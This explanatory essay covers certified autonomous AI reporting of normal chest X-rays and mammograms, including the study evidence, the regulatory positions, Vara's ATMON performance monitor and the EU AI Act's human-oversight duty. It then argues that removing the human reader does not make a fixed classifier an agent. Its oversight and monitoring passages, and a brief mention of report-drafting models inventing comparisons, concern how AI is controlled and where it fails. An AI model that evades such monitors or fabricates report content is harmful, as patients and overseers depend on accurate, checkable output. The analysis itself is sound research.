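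Two products now have European Union certification to report normal scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does this for chest X-rays, and Vara's Autonomous Triage does it for screening mammograms. Both automate the work only partly, because the software issues a report only when it classifies a scan as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others.

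When ChestLink wrongly clears a patient, that patient misses the radiologist's reading they would otherwise have had, so the software has to miss far less disease than IDx-DR does to be worth using.

### How a threshold divides the work

Vara's models score each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and the software reports scans that score below the operating threshold as normal. Raising the threshold lets the software report more scans as normal, but some of the additional scans will show disease.

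Louis Plesner, a radiology researcher in Copenhagen, and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They collected chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals and divided them into "remarkable" ones, with findings that mattered, and "unremarkable" ones. They then tried three thresholds on an AI tool, a different product from ChestLink. The tool missed 0.1%, 1% and 2% of the remarkable X-rays and correctly cleared 24.5%, 47.1% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*

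Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays, half of them remarkable, and gets the same error rates:

| Threshold | Unremarkable X-rays the software reports | Remarkable X-rays it wrongly reports as normal | X-rays left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 245 | 1 | 1,754 |
| Middle | 471 | 10 | 1,519 |
| High | 527 | 20 | 1,453 |

Raising the threshold from low to middle spares radiologists 226 more unremarkable X-rays but adds nine misses, or about 25 X-rays spared per additional miss. Raising it from middle to high spares them only 56 more and adds ten misses, or fewer than six per additional miss. The easiest normal X-rays have the lowest scores, so each increase in the threshold adds harder cases, a larger share of which show disease.

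In their original reports, radiologists caught 87.2% of the remarkable X-rays, well below the tool's sensitivity at any of the three thresholds. But when Plesner and colleagues set the tool to be about as sensitive as the radiologists, it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, HCPLive reports. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's situation, and concludes that software must be more sensitive than a radiologist to replace one.

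Plesner said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that, at a strict enough threshold, software could have reported more than 20% of all the hospitals' chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists make. The study used old X-rays, and Plesner recommended a trial in live use before any wide rollout.

### ChestLink and its evidence

Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink in March 2022, which means the product complies with EU law. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four main risk classes for medical devices. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reported that Oxipit could now sell the software in 32 European countries and that Oxipit expected it to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company,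 bought Oxipit in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

Oxipit says it limits ChestLink to normal X-rays because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and because they know the patient's history, which the software does not use. ChestLink is meant for images that any radiologist would call normal.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) reported the first detailed test of ChestLink by outside researchers in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They ran the software on chest X-rays from 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region and used labels from three chest radiologists as the reference standard. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical abnormalities (99.8%). It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%). Those 120 were only 7.8% of all the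 X-rays, because most of the patients had something abnormal.

ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared as normal were abnormal, or one in 13. Only one of the 10 was critical, and many may have been minor, because Plesner and colleagues counted any departure from a fully normal image as abnormal. The radiologists' own reports had noted an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. Radiologists sometimes leave trivial findings out of a report, which may partly explain the 72.3% figure but hardly explains why they noted no abnormality in 6.5% of the critical X-rays.

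In a much larger UK comparison, Sonam Vadera, a medical student in Birmingham, and colleagues checked ChestLink's output against 82,761 clinical reports, which a language-processing program had sorted into normal and abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says that clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, while ChestLink reported 9,821 as normal, equal to 26.5% of the clinicians' total. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared. Vadera and colleagues judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, about one for every 650 X-rays cleared.

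The UK study used a weaker reference standard than the Danish one. It compared ChestLink's results with the original reports, so a tumor missed by both ChestLink and the clinician counted as agreement. But the UK study covered far more patients, and its figures imply a sensitivity of about 99%, close to the Danish result.

Finnish researchers tested ChestLink on primary care patients, who are healthier. According to Oxipit's summary, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays.

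| Study | Chest X-rays | Share that were normal | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 1,529 | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| UK | 82,761 | 45% | about 27% | about 12% |
| Finland | 9,579 | 48% | 36% | about 18% |

The last column shows the saving a radiology department would notice, which depends heavily on how healthy the patients are. All three figures are near the low end of Oxipit's forecast or below it. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a study at several hospitals, finds a similar saving of about 15% and cites earlier estimates of 8% to 17%.

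### Who signs the reports

ChestLink's certificate allows it to issue final reports, but a hospital can also use it with a radiologist checking everything. Oxipit recommends starting that way. A hospital first runs the software on old X-rays to see how many it could report, then lets it write preliminary reports under supervision, and only then lets it report alone.

Several of the best-known users have stopped at the second step. According to a case study from Oxipit, Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could report 15% to 20% of them as normal with 99.9% sensitivity. A physician there still validates each result before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. At Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital group, the software drafts reports for radiologists, and the group describes use without review as a future goal.

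Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania may already report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It uses ChestLink for routine checkups of employees and drivers, and healthy people can go home soon after the X-ray, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The fast results suggest that no radiologist reads the normal X-rays, but the article doesn't confirm it. Unilabs, a diagnostics company, has also agreed to build ChestLink into its work, but the announcement doesn't specify who would sign the reports.

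ChestLink therefore has clinical autonomy at only some of the sites that use it. In Leiden, it works more like a triage program that also drafts reports.

The UK does not currently allow autonomous reporting. Its rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Under data protection law, patients can also opt out of significant decisions that a computer makes alone, so a hospital would still need a person to report the images of those who do.

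### The radiologists' objections

In June 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA wrote jointly to the FDA to oppose autonomous AI in radiology. At an FDA workshop that February, developers had proposed ways to get such software authorized. The letter's signatories, Howard Fleishon of the ACR and Bruce Haffty of RSNA, replied that a safe level of autonomy was "a long way off" (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*).

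Fleishon and Haffty worried most that software tested in one place would fail in another. Hospitals use different scanners and settings and treat different patients, and published studies had often found that algorithms did poorly outside the places that developed them. They also saw no reliable way to make sure an algorithm kept working over the years. They wanted the FDA to require tests at many sites and to monitor products after they went on sale. They argued that the FDA should not create a route to market for autonomous AI until supervised AI had a longer record.

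They also raised an objection that more testing would not resolve. A radiologist takes the patient's circumstances into account and may notice an unexpected second problem. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who knew the history could recommend one in the report.

The letter supported some autonomous uses of AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that Fleishon and Haffty welcomed software that would look for osteoporosis, emphysema or fatty liver in scans taken for other reasons and send the results straight to the patient's care team. The software would add findings to scans that a radiologist was reading anyway.

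The results from Denmark, Finland and the UK partly answer the first objection for ChestLink, since its sensitivity was about 99% or higher in all three countries. The worry about performance over time is harder to answer. Hospitals normally catch reporting errors through audits that compare one radiologist's reading with another's, and Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals lose this check when no radiologist reads the scan. They suggest having radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software cleared.

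Random checks would reveal a serious breakdown but are a poor way to find rare errors. In the UK study, 15 of the 9,821 cleared X-rays had clinically significant disagreements. A hospital that re-read 500 of them at random would expect to find fewer than one such case, so it could not tell whether the error rate had doubled.

Some radiologists think their colleagues are protecting work that no longer needs them. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist rechecks. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha wanted software to read portable chest X-rays and answer a few set questions, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The comparison works better for an X-ray that a doctor orders to answer one question than for an X-ray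 of a smoker with weight loss, whose doctor does not yet know what to look for.

Warren Gefter, an emeritus professor at the same university, argued against Jha. Gefter said that fully autonomous reading would need continuous, real-time detection of drift (gradual change in a model's performance as patients or equipment change), and that no method was reliable enough. But Gefter made an exception for narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays, where AI does well and is already used autonomously in some cases. The two therefore disagreed much more about software that reports everything than about software like ChestLink.

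Amy Hong of Stanford objected at the session that AI models that draft full reports sometimes invent things, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. She estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain unsupported statements, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. This problem is serious for a program that describes any abnormality it finds, but much less so for one that only decides whether an X-ray is normal.

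In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The public may be more doubtful. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by the UK's Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

Taking away the normal X-rays would also leave radiologists with cases that are harder on average, which could tire them and lead to more mistakes. Nash and colleagues add that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure of what one looks like. Trainees would have the same difficulty, and the proposed remedy is to keep giving them some normal X-rays to read.

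### The position in the United States

The FDA does not appear to have authorized any software that reports chest X-rays or mammograms without a radiologist. Its rule for triage software would not cover ChestLink, because ChestLink removes cases from the reading queue, which the rule does not allow. A company could ask the FDA to create a new device class, as IDx did for retinopathy.

Recent FDA decisions all keep a radiologist involved. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for software that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as computer-aided detection, which assists a reader. The FDA has also given Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale,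 to two programs that draft radiology reports. Aidoc's program leaves final approval to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the other designation in late November, for a program that uses a foundation model.

A manufacturer has asked the FDA to let experienced companies sell new detection, diagnosis and triage software without a fresh review each time. The petition concerns software that works alongside a reader, so granting it would not permit autonomous reporting. In its comments, the ACR (2026) asked the FDA to keep the petition's condition that users be able to interpret the images without the software. It also wanted companies to take part in an independent national registry tracking each product's performance in everyday use. Fleishon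 and Haffty had raised the same problem of performance over time six years earlier.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

Vara announced on September 2, 2026, that it had received EU certification for Autonomous Triage, also as a Class IIb device. In its press release, Vara (2026) calls the software the first breast AI anywhere certified to report screening exams as normal without a radiologist. The software may report exams it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads the rest. The certificate covers organized screening of the general population. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the certificate does not cover women who come to a clinic with symptoms.

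Even with certification, each country's screening guidelines would have to allow autonomous reporting before programs could use it. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect programs to adopt it immediately. More than half of Germany's organized breast screening already runs on Vara's software, according to the company, but radiologists read the exams.

### What the PRAIM study can support

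Vara describes PRAIM, a study of German breast screening, as an important part of the evidence for its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women who had mammograms at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Exclusions for missing results and cancellations left 461,818 women in the analysis. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Vara's co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote the paper.

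Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as German screening rules require. Each could choose to use a viewer with Vara's AI, which tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal". A "safety net" feature showed a warning when a radiologist was about to mark as normal an exam that the AI had rated highly suspicious. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used this viewer.

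Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. These figures are adjusted because some radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious exams. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to exams that could plausibly have ended up in either group. Before the correction, the cancer detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

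The increase in cancer detection is little evidence for or against autonomous triage. Warnings from the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and a warning only works if a radiologist sees it. Letting the software report normal exams without a radiologist cannot by itself find more cancers. At best it saves time and spares healthy women a false alarm.

A more relevant calculation by Eisemann and colleagues assumed that nobody had read the exams the AI tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. Cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag, and only 20 of them had cancer. Automation would have missed those 20 cancers and spared the other 1,885 women the extra tests.

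The true loss might be somewhat larger. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the AI's tags, they found one cancer for about every 4,300 exams tagged "normal". In the AI group, they found one for every 7,700. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at exams already tagged "normal", though the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized. At the control group's rate, the AI group's tagged exams would have contained about 36 detectable cancers instead of 20, which is still few compared with the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in that group.

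Neither figure includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some of those appear between screenings and others at the next one, and Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count them. The calculation also could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the more suspicious exams. PRAIM provides good evidence, from 12 sites and five makes of equipment, that the AI rarely tags a visible cancer as normal. A direct test of autonomous triage would have to leave the exams tagged as normal unread and follow the women afterward.

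### ATMON, the monitor

Vara says it got its certificate largely because of ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a separate system that sets the operating threshold for each screening site and then monitors how the AI performs there. It tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the state of the software, daily performance signals, and the site's rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

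There is good evidence that these systems need monitoring at the sites that use them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service. The AI did well on 115,973 old mammograms. But when the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new data differed too much from the old. If the threshold had stayed fixed, the AI could have cleared too many or too few exams without anyone noticing.

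Cancers that the AI wrongly clears would be very hard to monitor directly. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, and at the study's rate the AI would tag about 1,150 of them as normal. Across the whole study, radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 tagged exams, so the AI would wrongly clear about one detectable cancer every five months at such a site. If that rate of missed cancers doubled, the site would need years of data to be sure, and the missed cancers would be found only when the women developed symptoms or returned for screening.

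ATMON therefore relies mostly on faster, indirect signs, such as a new machine or a sudden change in the share of exams that the AI labels normal. These should reveal a sudden fault quickly, but are less likely to reveal a slow decline in the AI's ability to recognize one uncommon type of cancer. Vara has not published the limits that trigger a return to full reading, or any study of how quickly ATMON detects a problem.

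Muff compares the arrangement to an airplane's autopilot, which flies the long, steady stretches while pilots handle takeoff and landing. However, pilots stay in the cockpit, where they can see the instruments. A radiologist at a Vara site would not see the exams the AI had cleared and would depend on ATMON to report problems.

### The AI Act's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices of this class as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it too much, and override its output or stop it. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks and autonomy.

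The duty does not require a person to check every result. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical diagnosis. The Act is therefore probably not a reason for Leiden's physicians to validate every ChestLink report, although Oxipit's case study suggests it is. Dutch medical law may still require them to do so.

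Vara says ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the Act demands. The press release says the Act "will require" such oversight, while Muff's article treats the requirement as already in force. According to The Next Web, the press release is correct because the EU has postponed the requirement for medical devices until August 2, 2028. Vara's certificate comes under a different law, the Medical Device Regulation, so it does not settle whether ATMON satisfies the Act's Article 14.

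ATMON helps with part of the duty, since it monitors the AI for abnormal behavior and can stop it from reporting alone. But ATMON is software, and Article 14 requires oversight by people. Somebody at the screening program or at Vara would have to understand ATMON's signals and have the authority to suspend autonomous reporting even when ATMON had not. Vara has not publicly identified who that would be.

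Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation", which is harder to apply to individual patients. A radiologist can return a whole site to human reading, but cannot reverse a mistaken report on one woman's mammogram without a reason to look at it. Regulators could decide that the power to open any exam on request is enough, or require programs to have radiologists read a sample of the cleared exams.

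## Why removing the human reader does not make a classifier an agent

When ChestLink reports a normal X-ray by itself, it does a job that used to belong to a radiologist, and a radiologist is an agent by anyone's definition. It is tempting to think that the software takes on the radiologist's agency along with the job. The argument against this has four steps:

1. A locked classifier is a fixed function. Call it f. For an image x it always gives the label f(x).
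2. With a reader, a patient's care depends on f(x), on the image itself and on whatever else the reader knows. Without a reader, it depends on f(x) and on how the clinic carries out the instruction. In both cases f is the same function.
3. Whether a system is an agent depends on how it selects its outputs, and a locked classifier selects them by applying f.
4. So if the classifier was not an agent while a radiologist read every image, it does not become one when the radiologist stops.

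The argument establishes only that removing the human reader adds no agency, so the classifier is not an agent afterward if it was not one before. Being a fixed function does not settle whether it was one before. A chess program can also be a fixed function, from positions to moves, and it may search through thousands of lines of play to compute each move.

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. Chan and colleagues list directness of impact as one factor that increases a system's agency, and a label affects the patient more directly when nobody reviews it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Removing the reader arguably gives a classifier more affordances. But Bengio and colleagues call a system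 agentic only if it has all three, so more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, connecting a thermostat to a larger furnace increases its effect on the house without making it more of an agent.

Step 2 simplifies what happens in practice. A company that removes the reader will often change the operating threshold too, because software that works alone needs to miss fewer cases. Changing the threshold slightly changes the function the software computes, but people choose the new threshold, and the software still only compares a score with a number.

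### Changing what an action leads to

One way to test whether a system is an agent is to change the effects of its actions and see whether its behavior changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition on this idea. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit, however, would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it.

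The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse goes right. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left.

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues separate events, such as the mouse's move, from the rules that govern them. Let R_D be the rule by which a system makes its decision D, and R_U the rule by which an outcome U depends on what came before. The decision aims at U if, with every other rule held fixed, there are two settings r and r′ for which

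P(R_D | do(R_U = r)) ≠ P(R_D | do(R_U = r′))

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the rule rather than observing it. Two further conditions rule out other explanations. The decision rule must still respond when the experimenter cuts off all of U's effects, because otherwise the system might be pursuing only some later outcome. It must also stop responding when the experimenter cuts off all of D's effects, because an agent has no reason to adapt an action that does nothing.

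Suppose that everyone in a town who gets a positive IDx-DR result goes to the same eye clinic, and that the clinic begins to injure people with botched laser treatment. R_U has changed, because "refer" now leads to harm instead of treatment. A family doctor who learned of this would send patients somewhere else. IDx-DR would still return "refer to an eye care professional" for the same photographs, because its R_D is f, which is locked. The two sides of the inequality are equal, so by this test the program is not an agent.

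A fair comparison must allow for the fact that a doctor who had heard nothing about the clinic would also keep referring people to it. Kenton and colleagues address this by requiring a change that the system can find out about, for instance over many repeated trials. The family doctor would eventually notice patients coming back with worse sight. IDx-DR could run for ten years without learning anything about the clinic, because its only input is retinal photographs and it keeps nothing from one patient to the next.

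The lock matters less here than it seems to, because a fixed function can still respond to new consequences if its input includes information about them and its output depends on that information. Many systems built on large language models also have parameters that stay fixed in use, but if a user types that the clinic is injuring people, the next recommendation may well be different. IDx-DR's input includes no information about consequences, and its output does not depend on any.

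The test's result does depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton's team never defines what counts as a rule and what counts as an event. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram marks the rules separately. The choice makes little difference for IDx-DR, because no reasonable diagram would show the locked program responding to the eye clinic.

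### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view of agency. He argued that we may treat anything as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when that helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

The fixed-function argument still seems to hold even though we can describe IDx-DR as wanting people with retinopathy to see a specialist. We could similarly describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, so such a description isn't enough to show that something is an agent.

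Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a calculation that limits how freely people can use it. They compare two kinds of description. A "device" description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behavior, and M_g the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

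P(agent | behavior) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

In one experiment with this method, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the calculated probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability was below one in 100 million. The device description also fit better when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path without mentioning a goal, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

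Describing the stone as an agent fails for a similar reason, since a wish to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. Dennett's own borderline case was the thermostat. The mechanical description, "heat when the temperature is below the setting", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting", so neither has a clear advantage.

For IDx-DR, the rival descriptions might be "label the photographs as expert graders would" and "protect people with retinopathy by getting them to a specialist". They predict nearly the same outputs until the eye clinic becomes harmful. Suppose that each referral of a patient with obvious disease then has a probability of 90% under the labeling description and 10% under the protective description, which assumes that the program has information about the harm. If the probability that IDx-DR is an agent starts at 50%, it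 falls to 10% after one referral and to about 0.1% after three.

Saying that the program still has a goal, because it wants referrals whatever they lead to, adds nothing to the labeling rule, since both predict exactly the same behavior.

A harder case is the policy network in AlphaGo, the part of the Go program that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that it is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. So a fixed function is not always best described as a device. Retinal software also has a long list of weights, but "its outputs match expert grades" is a short description that doesn't mention a goal. Nobody has a comparably short account of good Go moves that leaves out winning.

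*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also defines agency by behavior, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. In eye screening, the obvious obstacle is that patients miss appointments. When a patient in the ACCESS trial did not follow up on a positive result, a system that steered toward treatment would have tried something else, such as sending a reminder or finding a nearer clinic. The screening program could not do this, and its work on each patient ended when it produced the label.

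### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett's idea also underlies the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Somebody first suggests a goal, in the form of a utility function U that gives each outcome a number. The score is the extent to which "this system pursues U" predicts its behavior better than "this system chooses at random". For a single decision D with n options,

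MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ log π_β(D | inputs) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, E_π is the average over that behavior, and π_β is the behavior to expect from something that pursues U with competence β. It would choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. For a series of decisions, the terms are added.

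In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

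MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. This is a problem for the fixed-function argument, as a simplified version of the eye clinic example shows. Suppose that half the patients have retinopathy and that the program labels 90% of each half correctly. An outcome counts as +1 if a patient with retinopathy sees a specialist or a healthy patient does not, and −1 otherwise. If a human reader ignores the program and decides alone, the program's labels affect nobody and it scores 0. If the reader is removed and the staff follow the labels, the program's score rises to 0.37.

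By this measure, removing the reader does make the program look more goal-directed. But if the eye clinic became harmful, so that going there counted as −1 for every patient and staying away as +1, the program would still refer half of all patients, while a system pursuing good outcomes would refer none. No positive value of β would then predict the program's behavior better than chance, so the score would return to zero.

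| Situation | Locked classifier | System that always picks the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A reader decides alone | 0 | 0 |
| Staff follow the output | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Staff follow the output, and the eye clinic is harmful | 0 | 0.69 |

The score of 0.37 came from a match that the developers built in between the labels and the patients' interests, and that match lasts only while referral helps patients. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the conditions under which it is measured. They suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton's team does, may separate true goals from accidental ones.

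They also warn that the choice of outcome matters. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own output, so measuring IDx-DR against its own labels would be pointless. Easy goals also provide little evidence. In a small grid game, the best strategy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the researchers extended the target from one square to three. A single choice between two labels provides very little evidence too, which is a reason to treat even the 0.37 with caution.

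### The optimizer that made the classifier

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusted the parameters of IDx-DR's lesion detectors to reduce their errors. This optimization can mislead people into thinking that the finished program is still trying to reduce something.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to distinguish agents from non-agents. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. They draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't once its parameters are frozen.

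Even the training of a retinal classifier does not depend on what happens to patients. Training compares the classifier's outputs with expert labels, so different labels would have produced a different classifier. Harmful treatment at an eye clinic would not have changed it, because the training data contains nothing about treatment. Only the people at the company could respond to that harm, by warning clinics or withdrawing the product.

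There is more reason to suspect agency in a locked policy that came from reinforcement learning. A program that learned to adjust drug doses from rewards for patients' blood pressure would be just as fixed as IDx-DR, but its training would have searched for actions that change an outcome. Kenton and colleagues write that anyone looking for goal-directed behavior should often include the process that created the system.

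Bengio and colleagues think that ordinary training, which rewards a classifier for giving high probability to the correct label, does not give it a goal. They say the classifier does have a preference if its developers give one class twice as much weight as the other. By that standard, much medical screening software would have a slight preference, because missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. If a developer counts a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, the program should refer a patient whenever 2p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of disease, so it refers anyone with p above one third.

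People decided in advance which of two kinds of error the classifier should prefer, and the software does nothing to bring about a world with fewer missed cases. If agency comes in degrees, this preference may put the classifier a little above zero on goal-directedness, but removing the human reader does not change that.

### Four combinations

Part of the confusion between autonomy and agency goes back to 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a "weak notion of agency" with four properties: autonomy, the ability to interact with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea that agency is a spectrum back to them. A reader can easily mistake autonomy, the first property listed, for the whole definition.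 IDx-DR lacks at least initiative, since it does nothing until somebody sends it photographs.

The two qualities can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Little agency | Much agency |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews the result | CADe software that marks possible nodules for a radiologist | A system that searches a patient's records, plans further tests and drafts the orders, each of which a doctor must approve |
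| No clinician reviews the result | IDx-DR | A system that adjusts a patient's drugs over several weeks to reach a target, with no doctor reviewing each change |

An insulin pump whose controller plans doses ahead would fall somewhere between the two columns.

An agent need not act alone, so the top right cell is possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to work without its user's involvement. One of the paper's imaginary agents can only use a calculator, but it runs all day in the background without supervision. Another has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. The second has more agency but less autonomy than the first.

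Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose. They define five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and show how one imaginary research agent could work at all five with the same model and tools. A hospital could do something similar with the drafting system in the table. If it stopped requiring a doctor's approval, the system would move to the bottom row immediately. Changing the approval rules would not move IDx-DR to the right-hand column, because that would require a different program.

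Their concept of agency depends heavily on tools, which makes it closer to affordances than to goals. A program with many tools and no goal would be hard to classify under it. The concept does fit most of the language-model agents that hospitals are likely to encounter, because they have both tools and goals.

### Pressure on tools to become agents

Even if today's classifiers are not agents, their successors might be. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI tools, which only answer questions or carry out instructions, will tend to lose out to agents. Grey and Segerie take up this argument, writing that few people want a low error rate for its own sake, but many want a particular result, such as finding an old photo. Getting results in a changing world requires revising plans along the way, so a system that can do this is worth more than one that needs an instruction for every step.

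The argument applies well to eye screening. A clinic wants its patients to keep their sight, and a positive label doesn't help a patient who never sees a specialist. A company could add software that finds overdue patients, then books their appointments, then decides whom to call again and what to say to them. Each addition would be useful and probably harmless. The finished product might persistently pursue completed eye exams, with the original classifier as one component.

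Regulation would slow only part of this. The FDA reviews significant changes to a diagnostic algorithm, but US law generally does not treat appointment scheduling software as a medical device. The most agent-like parts of such a product could therefore be released with less scrutiny than the classifier they surround.

This is a prediction about what companies will build, so it does not count against the fixed-function argument. It has done well outside medicine, where Feng and colleagues could already list agents that browse the web, write code and do research. Grey and Segerie call the economic incentives "inexorable", which is harder to accept because developers decide what to connect to a model, and customers in a regulated field sometimes pay for a product that does less.

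### Useful predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organization LawZero, has made the fullest case that society could have very capable AI that is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. They want researchers to use it for science and as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

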